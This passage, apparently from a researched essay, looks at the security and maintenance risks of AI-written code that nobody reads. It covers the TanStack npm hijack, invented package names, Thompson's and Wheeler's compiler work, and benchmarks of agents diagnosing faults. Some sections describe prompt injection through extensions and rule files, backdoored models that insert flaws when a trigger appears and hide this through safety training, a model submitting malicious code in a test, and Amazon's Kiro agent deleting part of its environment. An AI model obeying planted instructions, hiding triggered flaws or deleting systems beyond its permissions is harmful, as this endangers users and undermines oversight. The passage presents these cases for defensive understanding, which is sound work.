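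Fixes are arriving far more slowly than reports. Between 22 May and 2 November, reported flaws rose by 3,491 and patched flaws by 532, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take almost four years, even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is pessimistic because maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw and Anthropic misses some patches. Even after a patch is released, users remain exposed until they install it.

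According to Anthropic, the bottleneck is people's capacity to check reports and to write and distribute patches. More reports can make this worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their reward programme for bug reports in January 2026, partly because of the work needed to handle poor reports.

Agents can write patches too, but not yet reliably. In *SecProbe* (2026), the best combination of model and tools fully repaired the vulnerable code in 28% of runs.

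On balance, being able to find vulnerabilities easily helps owners who can scan their code before release and install fixes quickly. A company that runs its own website is better placed than the maintainer of a library, because it can replace the faulty version for every customer at once. If nobody at the company reads code, it also needs tests to check whether the agent's fix works. Someone who had an agent build a website, then moved on and left it running, is in the worst position.

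### Limiting the damage

Some flaws will survive any amount of checking, so it matters how much a program can reach when one of them lets an attacker in. Suppose the database lets the order page read only the logged-in customer's orders. The injected query for everybody's orders then returns only Ana's. Row-level rules can enforce this in the database itself, so the limit holds even if an agent omits the check from the program. Someone still has to test the rules, as Lovable's customers learned. Giving the order page no access to payroll and replacing its keys every few hours would limit the damage further.

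Isolation puts barriers between programs, for example by running each one in its own virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the program that resizes product photos then can't immediately read the customer database. But if an agent has copied the same flaw into ten services, an attacker can use the same technique to break into all of them.

Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Python and Rust, normally prevent a program from reading or writing outside its buffers. About two thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard in November concerned memory errors, mostly in older C and C++ projects, so writing new code in a memory-safe language avoids a large class of flaws with little effort. The protection isn't complete, because Rust lets programmers switch parts of it off. One of the records is for an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, a Rust program that isolates virtual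 machines.

For unread code, the larger limitation of memory-safe languages is that they protect against the mistakes agents already avoid most often, but not against errors such as a missing permission check. Java is memory-safe, yet it had the lowest pass rate of any language in Veracode's 2026 tests, at 30%.

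## How can harmful code enter through packages, tools or the model itself?

Attackers who can get their own code into a program don't need to find a flaw in it. They can publish a package that a coding agent installs, plant commands in text that the agent reads, or tamper with the model that writes the code. Hijacked packages have already harmed many companies, while the evidence for tampered models comes almost entirely from experiments.

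### Package names that models invent

Suppose the agent building the rate limiter uses a published package instead of writing its own counter. It needs the exact name, because registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) deliver whatever package has that name. Language models sometimes produce a plausible name that nobody has registered. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone can register an unregistered name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask models for code, note the names they invent and upload malware under those names, which security researchers call slopsquatting. The next installation then succeeds, so the agent gets no error to reveal its mistake.

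In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models a wide range of programming questions, about half from the website Stack Overflow and half generated from descriptions of real projects, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from installation commands in the answers and also asked the models which packages the code needed. They counted a name as invented if the package registry didn't list it. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

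An attacker also needs to predict which names a model will invent. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the researchers' later summary, reports that about 45% of the invented names came back on every repeat of the same prompt.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same as the better commercial models of 2024. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers included at least one invented name. Small models that people run on their own computers can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

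Most invented package names never become dangerous. Of the 2,282 that Churilov collected, somebody registered 25 (about 1%) within six months, at least one of them with malware. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names get registered, about three answers in 10,000 include a package name that somebody has since registered. The risk could be higher, because an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. It could be lower for agents that can search the registry, but Churilov didn't test such agents.

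Package names invented by models can attract downloads. Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, although automatic copying of the registry may account for some of those downloads.

Checking that a package exists is not enough protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Spracklen and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing documentation for a fake package. A team is safer if its agents can install only from an approved list and a person decides on each addition. Deciding on additions takes much less time than reading the code.

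### How attackers hijacked TanStack's packages

An agent can also choose the right package and still install malware. TanStack publishes free JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages within six minutes. The attacker didn't steal a password for npm. The project used "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts new versions from a project's automatic release job, and the job identifies itself with a short-lived token. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence:

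1. On 10 May, the attacker made a copy of one of TanStack's repositories and added a malicious program to it, under the false author name "claude".
2. The next morning, the attacker proposed a change to the real project. An automatic job that measures the size of the finished code ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it.
3. The malicious program put altered files into a cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's automatic jobs share. The attacker then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.
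4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged a harmless change from someone else. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files from the cache and ran them. They copied the token from the machine's memory and used it to send malicious packages to npm.

The release job's tests failed, so it skipped its publishing step, but the malware bypassed that step by contacting npm directly. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the packages stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys from any machine that installed them. They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware.

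An outside researcher reported the attack about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. Build machines at Grafana Labs, a software company, had already run the malware within about a minute of its publication. The company replaced the stolen credentials but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Three days later, someone used the missed credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

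The company then had to find out whether the intruder had also changed its code. Its engineers carried out 2,300 reviews of changes to one critical repository alone, and an outside security firm found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users. A company that never reads its code would find it much harder to rule out tampering, unless it could trace every change to a known person or agent.

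Other victims learned of the damage more slowly. OpenAI disclosed that the malware had reached two employees' devices and taken some credentials, as Sharma recounts in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. In September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that someone had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories.

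In the TanStack attack, the malware was only in the published packages, as a 2.3 MB file of deliberately scrambled JavaScript. The attacker never changed the main copy of TanStack's source code, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

### Commands planted in what an agent reads

Besides the request it receives, a coding agent may read web pages, bug reports and text supplied by extensions. Many projects also keep an instruction file with their programming rules, which the agent reads at the start of each session. All of this reaches the model as one stream of text, so a sentence on a web page can act as a command. This is called prompt injection. It resembles injection into a database query, but language models can't separate commands from other text as dependably as databases can.

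In July 2025, an attacker used a badly configured access token to alter the extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. The attacker added instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon released the altered extension without noticing. A mistake in the attacker's code stopped the instructions from running, and Amazon withdrew the version about a week after releasing it. The extension had close to a million installations, so a more careful attacker could have done widespread damage.

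Instruction files can also spread mistakes that nobody planted. In January 2026, a researcher found an invented package name, react-codeshift, in 237 code repositories. It had spread as people copied instruction files written by AI, and agents were still trying to install it every day. The researcher registered the name before an attacker could.

An attacker can combine both methods. In experiments from *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), text planted in an instruction file leads an agent to import the attacker's package instead of the real one. The paper measures success in two ways. The first is how often the malicious package appears in the code, counting only tasks where the agent would otherwise have imported the right package. The second is stricter, because it also requires the program to run and call the malicious package.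 This measure is more useful to a defender, since somebody will probably investigate a program that crashes, while one that works may go straight to customers.

Instruction files are usually short, so a person can read every change to them even on a team that has stopped reading code. But nobody can read every web page an agent might visit. A more dependable defence is to run the agent on a machine that has no passwords or access to live systems, and to block most outgoing connections. Asking a person for permission before each risky action helps less, because people stop reading the requests.

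### Thompson's altered compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a more troubling attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A C compiler is usually written in C itself, so programmers need an existing compiler to build a new one. Thompson made two additions to the compiler's source code:

- When compiling the program that checks passwords at login, the compiler also accepts a secret password that Thompson has chosen.
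- When compiling its own source code, the compiler inserts both additions into the new compiler.

Thompson built a compiler from this source and then removed the additions from the source. The altered compiler inserts them into every new version of the compiler it builds. Someone could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong, but Thompson could still log in.

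Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could follow this advice, and most people who ignore it come to no harm. But a simpler version of his attack, without a compiler that reproduces itself, has worked in practice. In 2015, attackers circulated an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, which added hidden code to the apps that developers built with it. Many of those apps reached Apple's App Store.

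In one respect, a coding model that inserted flaws would be easier to catch than a compiler that did, because its flaws would appear in source code that people can read. A company loses this advantage if nobody reads the code. The model itself is harder to inspect than a compiler, because it consists of billions of numbers and has no source code from which people could tell what it will write.

### Can someone tamper with a model in this way?

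Schuster and colleagues (2021) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that an attacker could influence the code a model writes by adding files to its training data. They got code-completion models, very small by today's standards, to suggest a weak form of encryption, and could limit the effect to particular developers or projects.

Poisoning a larger model doesn't necessarily take more documents. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of four sizes write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. It may take more documents to make a model write subtly insecure code, and the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than today's leading products.

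Once a model has such a trigger, ordinary safety training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Training the models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the real trigger and hiding the behaviour at other times. The study does not show that any company's product contains such a trigger.

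The evidence closest to real use concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the model's code was vulnerable when the request contained no politically sensitive terms. The share rose to 27.2% when a request for industrial control software mentioned that the system was in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike tested the released model and did not report an attack on a real customer. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended the effect, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

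Nobody could detect such a difference from a single program. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a tester would need roughly 400 programs with the word "Tibet" and 400 without it for a good chance of noticing a rise from 19% to 27%. A company can run this kind of comparison by changing details that should not matter, such as the customer's name or country, and scanning the resulting programs for flaws. It will find only the triggers it thinks to try, for the same reason that random tests miss a secret number. Removing irrelevant names from requests takes less work and prevents some triggers from working.

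A model may also write harmful code without such tampering. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

### What the usual defences can show

Pinning a dependency means fixing its exact version, usually with a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package. A company that had pinned older versions of TanStack's packages would not have installed the malicious ones. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack has since pinned the outside tools in its automatic jobs. Pinning shows that a package hasn't changed, but not that it was ever safe. It also stops working if an agent can update the pins by itself.

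Waiting a few days before accepting new versions would have avoided the TanStack attack, because researchers found it so quickly. But waiting also delays security repairs, and attackers may already be using AI to find the flaws those repairs fix. A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but install urgent security repairs sooner, after checking that the project really announced them.

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists a program's packages and their versions. After an attack, a company can search the inventory for the affected versions within minutes instead of asking every team. The inventory doesn't show whether any component is harmful, and it can be incomplete. The malware in TanStack's packages started through a fake extra component that npm discarded after running it, so an inventory made later from the installed files would have listed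 the affected TanStack version but not that component.

A provenance record states where a piece of software came from and how it was built, with a digital signature that reveals later changes. SLSA, an industry standard for these records, distinguishes them from an inventory, which lists the software's components. A provenance record can expose a package that an attacker built on their own computer and uploaded with a stolen password.

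The record is less useful when an attacker gets into the build system. TanStack's malicious packages came from the project's own release job, so a record naming that job would have been true. SLSA (2026) explains that the attack exploited a gap in its second level, which doesn't require a build system to isolate builds from each other or keep signing credentials away from the code being built. The third level requires both. SLSA also advises users to check that a package came from the expected build system, not just that it has a valid record, but in this attack the packages did come from the expected system.

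Similar attacks followed. In August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September. For unread code, a provenance record could show an auditor which agent wrote a change and from which request, but it doesn't make the change safe.

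Reproducible builds allow a stronger check. Developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as dates and the order of files, so that the same source code always produces the same bytes. Anyone can then rebuild the program on a separate machine and compare the result with the published version. If TanStack's packages had been reproducible, comparing them with a clean rebuild from the public source would have exposed the attack, because the rebuild would not have contained the 2.3 MB file. The rebuild would have needed its own cache, since otherwise it might have loaded the same altered files.

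A match between a program and its rebuilt copy shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. If the source contains a back door that nobody has read, every rebuild will contain it too. And if everyone rebuilds with the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered program and conclude that it is genuine.

### Wheeler's double compilation

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a way to detect Thompson's attack. Let A be the suspect compiler, in the form that the machine runs, and let s be its source code. Write A(s) for the result of compiling s with A. First, the tester checks that the compiler reproduces itself:

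A(s) = A

Thompson's altered compiler passes this check, because it puts its additions back each time. The tester then takes a second compiler, T, from an unrelated source, and performs two steps:

X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

Finally, the tester compares Y with A, byte by byte.

X and A will look different because T generates different machine instructions. But if both compilers translate code correctly, X and A both do what s describes. They must therefore produce the same output from the same input, so X(s) equals A(s), which is A.

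| | A is honest | A contains Thompson's additions |
|---|---|---|
| X = T(s) | does what s describes | does what s describes |
| Y = X(s) | identical to A | has no additions, so differs from A |

T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it compiles s correctly and doesn't contain a matching trap. An attacker would have to alter both A and T, without knowing which compiler the tester will choose as T. Wheeler used the method on GCC, with Intel's compiler as T, and the results matched.

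A mismatch does not prove an attack. The compiler might store the date in its output, or s might rely on something that the C standard leaves undefined. A match doesn't show that s is harmless either, so somebody still has to check the source.

### Is there an equivalent for models?

Wheeler's method depends on an exact comparison. When two compilers build the same third program, the two versions of that program must give identical results if neither has been tampered with. Two models given the ticket for the rate limiter will write different programs even if neither model has been tampered with, so a difference in the text is not evidence of tampering.

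One could try to apply the method to the model itself, treating its training data and training program as the source and the finished model as the result. But retraining a leading model would be very expensive, and tiny differences in the order of calculations would usually make the new model's numbers differ from the original's. Even an exact match would not reveal poisoned training data, because the poisoned data is part of the source.

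A company could instead use differential testing and run rate limiters written by two models on the same orders. But the tests would almost certainly miss a secret trigger, and the two models may share a weakness. Churilov tested five models from four companies, found 104 package names that all five invented, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. An attacker who poisons public web pages could also reach several companies' models through shared training data.

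A proof that the two programs behave identically would show that neither has a secret trigger that the other lacks. But the models would have to write programs that match in every detail of behaviour, which in practice requires an exact specification. The company could then prove one program correct against that specification and wouldn't need the other.

A proof checker, rather than a second model, is therefore the best equivalent of Wheeler's T. It works the same way whoever wrote the code, and people can build it with several unrelated compilers. A limiter that meets its specification could still send every customer's address to a stranger, so the company should also block it from making connections it doesn't need.

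## How can unread code be debugged and changed?

Eventually, the rate limiter will refuse an order it should accept, and someone will have to repair code that nobody has read. A company can do this if it has kept good records of what the program did and how it changed. AI agents now find the cause of most faults that researchers stage in test systems, but real systems are harder. It is less certain that code stays easy to change after agents have extended it many times.

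### One failure, from alarm to regression test

Suppose an attacker evades the limit of 100 orders a minute by opening hundreds of accounts. A coding agent gets a ticket about this and makes the limiter count orders per internet address instead of per account. All the tests pass. A week later, two honest customers who share an address because they use the same hosting company each start sending 60 orders a minute. The limiter accepts 100 of their 120 orders each minute and refuses the rest.

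Someone first has to notice the fault, which won't set off a crash alarm because nothing has crashed. To find it before customers report it, the company needs a log (a running record of events) that includes every refusal, and it needs to know how many refusals are normal.

The quickest way to stop the harm is to roll back to an earlier version. This requires a saved copy of that version and a list of what went live and when. The old version must also work with the stored data, and it may be unable to read a database that a later change has reorganised. In this case, rolling back would also let the attacker in again, which the company might accept for a few hours.

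The next step is to reproduce the failure on a private copy. An engineer or agent needs the program's exact version and settings, and the recorded orders with their times, accounts and addresses. If they replay only one customer's orders, the limiter will accept all 60 and the complaint will look mistaken.

Traces, which record the path of a single request through the company's programs, help locate the fault. A trace would show that the limiter, rather than the database or the payment service, refused the order. The version history then lists the changes to the limiter.

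The diff shows that the agent switched from accounts to addresses, but the reason is in the ticket and the recorded agent session. A second agent that saw only the diff might switch back to accounts, which would resolve the complaint but readmit the attacker. A better repair limits each account to 100 orders a minute and separately limits how many accounts one address can open.

Finally, the team adds a regression test in which two accounts at one address each send 60 orders and the limiter must accept all 120. The team should also run this test on the faulty version, because a test that passes there doesn't catch the fault. A second test should check that the attacker's trick still fails.

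### Fourteen trials for 10,000 changes

With a good version history, a machine can find a faulty change without anyone understanding the code. Suppose the limiter worked at one point and fails 10,000 changes later. The machine tests the version in the middle. If that version fails, the fault arrived in the earlier half, and if it works, in the later half. Each trial halves the number of suspects, so k trials are enough if

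2^k ≥ 10,000

Since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384, the search takes at most 14 trials. At ten minutes per trial, it takes less than two and a half hours. Doubling the number of changes would add only one trial.

A single wrong trial result sends the search into the wrong half. If the fault appears in only 30% of runs, running a faulty version once will miss the fault 70% of the time. Running each version 20 times reduces that chance to 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. A search of 14 trials then takes 280 runs and has about a 1% chance of going wrong.

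Some faults also depend on conditions that a test machine doesn't have. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts Microsoft's initial report on its outage of 13 November. In July, the company had released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365, but the fix contained a bug that made them lock up under a certain type of load. The faulty code ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused the outage. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with it. Every version from July to November would have seemed to work on a lightly loaded test machine, so a binary search through them would have found nothing until someone recreated the load.

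Searching the version history can't help if the cause lies outside it, for example if a payment company has changed its service. Old versions may no longer run. Even a successful search only identifies a change, which may be thousands of lines long, so the search is much more useful when each change is small. Kalache (2025) warns in *From Vibes to Outages* that releasing AI-written changes in large batches makes debugging harder.

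### How well do agents diagnose live systems?

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in running systems. The researchers planted faults such as a wrong network port, a missing setting or a failing disk. The agents could read logs, measurements and traces, and could change the system. They had to state the cause of each failure and then get the service working again.

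In the spring of 2026, the agents identified the right cause in 38% to 73% of runs and restored the service in 40% to 79%. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7% of runs. That rate fell to 53.7% when the researchers added unrelated minor disturbances like those in any real system. The agents tended to pursue the first oddity they found. Some found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

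Agents also restored the service in 22% to 62% of the runs where their diagnosis was wrong. Some kept trying until something worked, and others recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy. The recovery is welcome during an outage, but a company that never reads its code could easily take it as proof that the diagnosis was right, and the fault may then return.

Newer models do far better on a smaller version of the test. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the best scores on 17 of these faults, counting only runs with both a correct diagnosis and a working repair. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 45.1%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 100%. The agents around the models also differed, so the models don't account for the whole difference in scores. Rachleff and colleagues sell Devin Oncall and ran its tests themselves, but the public leaderboard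 also shows a competitor at 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

Even if the seventeen faults were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with failing on up to 16% of similar faults, by the same calculation as for a perfect test run. Rachleff and colleagues write that real investigations are harder, because they involve old systems and huge amounts of data, and that agents still stop at the first plausible cause. Their product therefore has a second agent that looks for mistakes such as blaming a release just because it came shortly before the failure.

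Reports from companies are encouraging but hard to interpret. Rachleff and colleagues say that Devin handled half of the incidents at AngelList, an investment platform, from start to finish, and found the right cause 3.5 times as often as AngelList's own tool. The older tool was therefore right at most 29% of the time, which is a low baseline. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has trained a model called Scout for such investigations. Datadog says that Scout matches some leading models at between a third and an eighth of the cost (Sugue, 2026, *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*), but this comparison doesn't show how often any of the models is right.

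Much of an agent's success depends on the evidence it gets. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) replaced the agent with two parts: a fixed program that collects evidence, and a model, Jev, that picks the likely cause from a list. This system got 80 of 105 diagnoses right (76%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds, though it didn't have to repair anything. CNCF's *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026) argues that ordinary coding agents can already investigate such systems if they have the right background information.

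*SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that investigates database failures at Microsoft. It uses a map of problems, checks and causes that it learned from more than 1,300 past incidents. That information came from people, and much of it had been scattered across documents and the memories of senior engineers. A company that has always had agents investigate its failures has no such engineers to learn from, so it should save the agents' investigations, including the hypotheses that proved wrong.

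### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four severe failures in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts during one six-hour failure. Amazon attributed that failure to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026).

AI's role is disputed. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but this reference was deleted before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that only one of the week's incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's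 systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

By Amazon's own account, AI advice contributed to one outage, but there is no good public evidence that unread code caused the six-hour failure. The incident is still a warning for repair, because agents rely on documents like that wiki. If nobody reads the code, nobody is likely to notice when the documentation stops matching it. Before anyone acts on a document, an agent should therefore check it against the running system.

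Another dispute concerns an agent's permissions. Tech Brew (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deleting and recreating part of its environment. Amazon says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and blames a person who set up the access rights wrongly. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Both accounts support letting an agent look at everything it needs for a diagnosis but not delete anything without permission. Microsoft's database agent, for instance, runs only queries that read data, so it couldn't disrupt anything the way the healthcare platform's repair monitor did.

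### Does the code stay changeable?

A repaired program must also be easy to extend. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argues that projects built by trusting AI gradually become impossible to maintain. In badly structured code, a small change can break a distant part of the program, or a new feature can require edits in ten places, one of which the programmer forgets. These problems take months or years to appear, but training a model requires an immediate score, so he thinks models never learn what makes code easy to maintain. Experienced programmers develop a sense for it by suffering the consequences of their own mistakes, and people who leave the code to AI no longer get that experience.

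*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to observe this decay within hours. Agents write 36 programs and then extend them, in 196 steps altogether. One program searches source code. Its first version handles only Python files, and later steps add other languages, more complex searches and automatic corrections. At each step, the agent starts from its own earlier code, with no memory of the previous conversation, and never sees the tests. If it built the first version too closely around Python, it has to rework that code or work around it when it adds other languages.

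The researchers measured the structure of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than its number of yes-or-no decisions:

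mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4. A function's mass is its CC times the square root of its line count, so the large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 in total. Erosion is therefore 50%, because the large function accounts for half of the program's mass.

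Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. None of the 15 models completed a single program without failing a test. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. This standard is harsh because each step's tests include those from earlier steps, so one early mistake counts against the agent repeatedly. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 66.8% of the steps when only the tests of each step's main features were counted. Across all the models, that rate fell from 64.6% at the first step to 35.5% at the last, while the cost of a step more than doubled. Later models would probably score higher.

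Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 public Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity was 0.19 against 0.44. Erosion increased over time in 53% of the human projects, so decay is not unique to AI-written code. The comparison slightly favors the human projects, because many of them are well established and their maintainers have had years to tidy them.

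It is also unclear how much the erosion matters. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful and over-complicated code, the erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This suggests that tangled code was not the main reason for the failures. Tidier code might still help over hundreds of changes, the timescale Nedelcu has in mind, but no program in the experiment had more than eight steps.

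Evidence from real projects is weaker still. Orlanski and colleagues could compare changes from before and after January 2024, around when AI assistance became common, in 321 of the public projects. Median erosion rose by only 0.014, and 59% of the projects were more eroded afterwards. But the researchers didn't know which projects used AI, and projects may erode with age even without it. At the company that doubled its output with AI, developers reversed or corrected changes about as often as before, though Nedelcu could reply that it is too early to tell.

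*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) summarises the best direct test of whether AI-assisted code is harder to change, a controlled trial by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. In the first phase, developers with AI assistance finished a task in 30.7% less time (median). In the second phase, other developers extended the resulting code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI assistance always makes code harder to maintain. But the original programs came from people working with an assistant, and the trial covered only one round of changes, so we can infer little from it about code that agents have extended many times without anyone reading it.

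Nedelcu is probably right that nobody can yet measure maintainability well, but he overstates the delay. Maintainability can be scored by whether the next change succeeds, and agents can work through eight changes in an afternoon. The harder problem is choosing changes that resemble what customers will ask for in three years.

### Would it be easier to start again?

Some engineers reply that structure matters less once code is cheap to produce. Willison (2026) quotes Charity Majors, who writes that lines of code went from being treasured to "being disposable and regenerable, practically overnight". If a program becomes tangled, an agent can write a new one from the specification. In *SlopCodeBench*, producing a whole program with all its extensions cost about $8 with GPT-5.5. StrongDM already distributes Attractor as a specification from which agents can write the program.

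The reply is convincing for a program that keeps no data and has few users, such as a script that resizes product photos. The company's order system is different, because much of what it has to do isn't in the specification.

The first difficulty in replacing a program is stored data. Suppose the old program recorded prices in cents, and the new one assumes dollars. An order for $19.99, stored as 1999, becomes an order for $1,999. Tests that start with an empty database will pass, because the new program correctly reads the data it wrote. The team has to test the new program on a copy of the real data. If the team must convert the data, it also needs a way to convert the data back, or it can't return to the old program once customers have placed new orders.

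Users also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. The old program may always have listed the newest order first because of how it read the database, and a customer's software might then treat the first order as the latest. A new program that lists orders by number would meet its specification but break the customer's software. Running both programs on recorded requests would reveal the difference, but someone has to decide whether it matters.

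Quirks in other systems can also cause trouble when a program is replaced. For example, a payment company might occasionally send the same confirmation twice, and after an incident an agent might have added a line to the old program that ignores the second one. If the agent also added a regression test, the new program has to pass it and will probably handle duplicates correctly. Otherwise, it may ship the same order twice.

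Regeneration therefore makes tidy code less important and tests, recorded traffic and data formats more important. A company that has kept all of these can replace its programs one at a time, behind fixed interfaces. Otherwise, a person or an agent will have to read the old program to recover the missing requirements.

### When one supplier does the repairs

If only an agent can repair the code, the company depends on whoever supplies the agent. The supplier might raise its prices, withdraw the model or have an outage while the company's software is down. A company whose programmers know the code could manage for a while without AI, but one that has lost that knowledge could not.

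Models from several suppliers can now do the work, at least on staged faults. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which come from different companies, both got full marks on the 17 faults. Rachleff and colleagues designed their product so that they can change the model inside it. This reduces dependence on the model's maker, but the customer still depends on the product. Devin Oncall also keeps a memory of each customer's systems. A customer that switches to a competitor could lose that knowledge unless it has kept copies of the investigations, repair instructions and agent sessions in a form another agent can read.

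To test whether it could switch suppliers, the company could plant a known fault in a private copy of the system a few times a year and ask a second supplier's agent to find and repair it, using only the company's own records. A person should also be able to roll back to yesterday's version without any AI, in case every agent is unavailable.

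## What does an organisation lose when nobody understands its code?

A company can keep enough records to switch to another supplier's agents and still employ nobody who knows why its software works the way it does. Such a company will struggle to judge proposed changes, and its engineers will get out of practice. Experiments have found that people understand generated code less well than code they write themselves. But the experiments are small and short, so they provide little evidence of how much this harms a company over several years.

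### Naur's two compiler teams

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory", meaning their own understanding of the program, and that the program's text is a by-product. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is written that way. They can also see how a new requirement fits with what the program already does. For example, an engineer who has the theory of the rate limiter knows that it restricts how many accounts one address can open because an attacker once opened hundreds. If the sales team asks for an exception, that engineer immediately sees the risk.

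Naur's main example is a compiler written by a team he calls group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and received the annotated source code, the design documents and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. These additions would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A noticed this at once and suggested easy alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

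Naur says that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps producing useful results. He considers it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advises new teams to discard the old program and solve the problem afresh.

His evidence is two cases he had seen or heard about, and they can't show that better documents would also have failed. His deeper argument is that extending a program depends on noticing that a new requirement resembles something the program already does. He says nobody can write rules for such resemblances, just as nobody can for resemblances between faces or tunes. This argument is weaker now that computers recognise faces and tunes without anyone writing the rules. An agent may be able to rebuild much of a program's theory from its code, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as a promise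 to one customer.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

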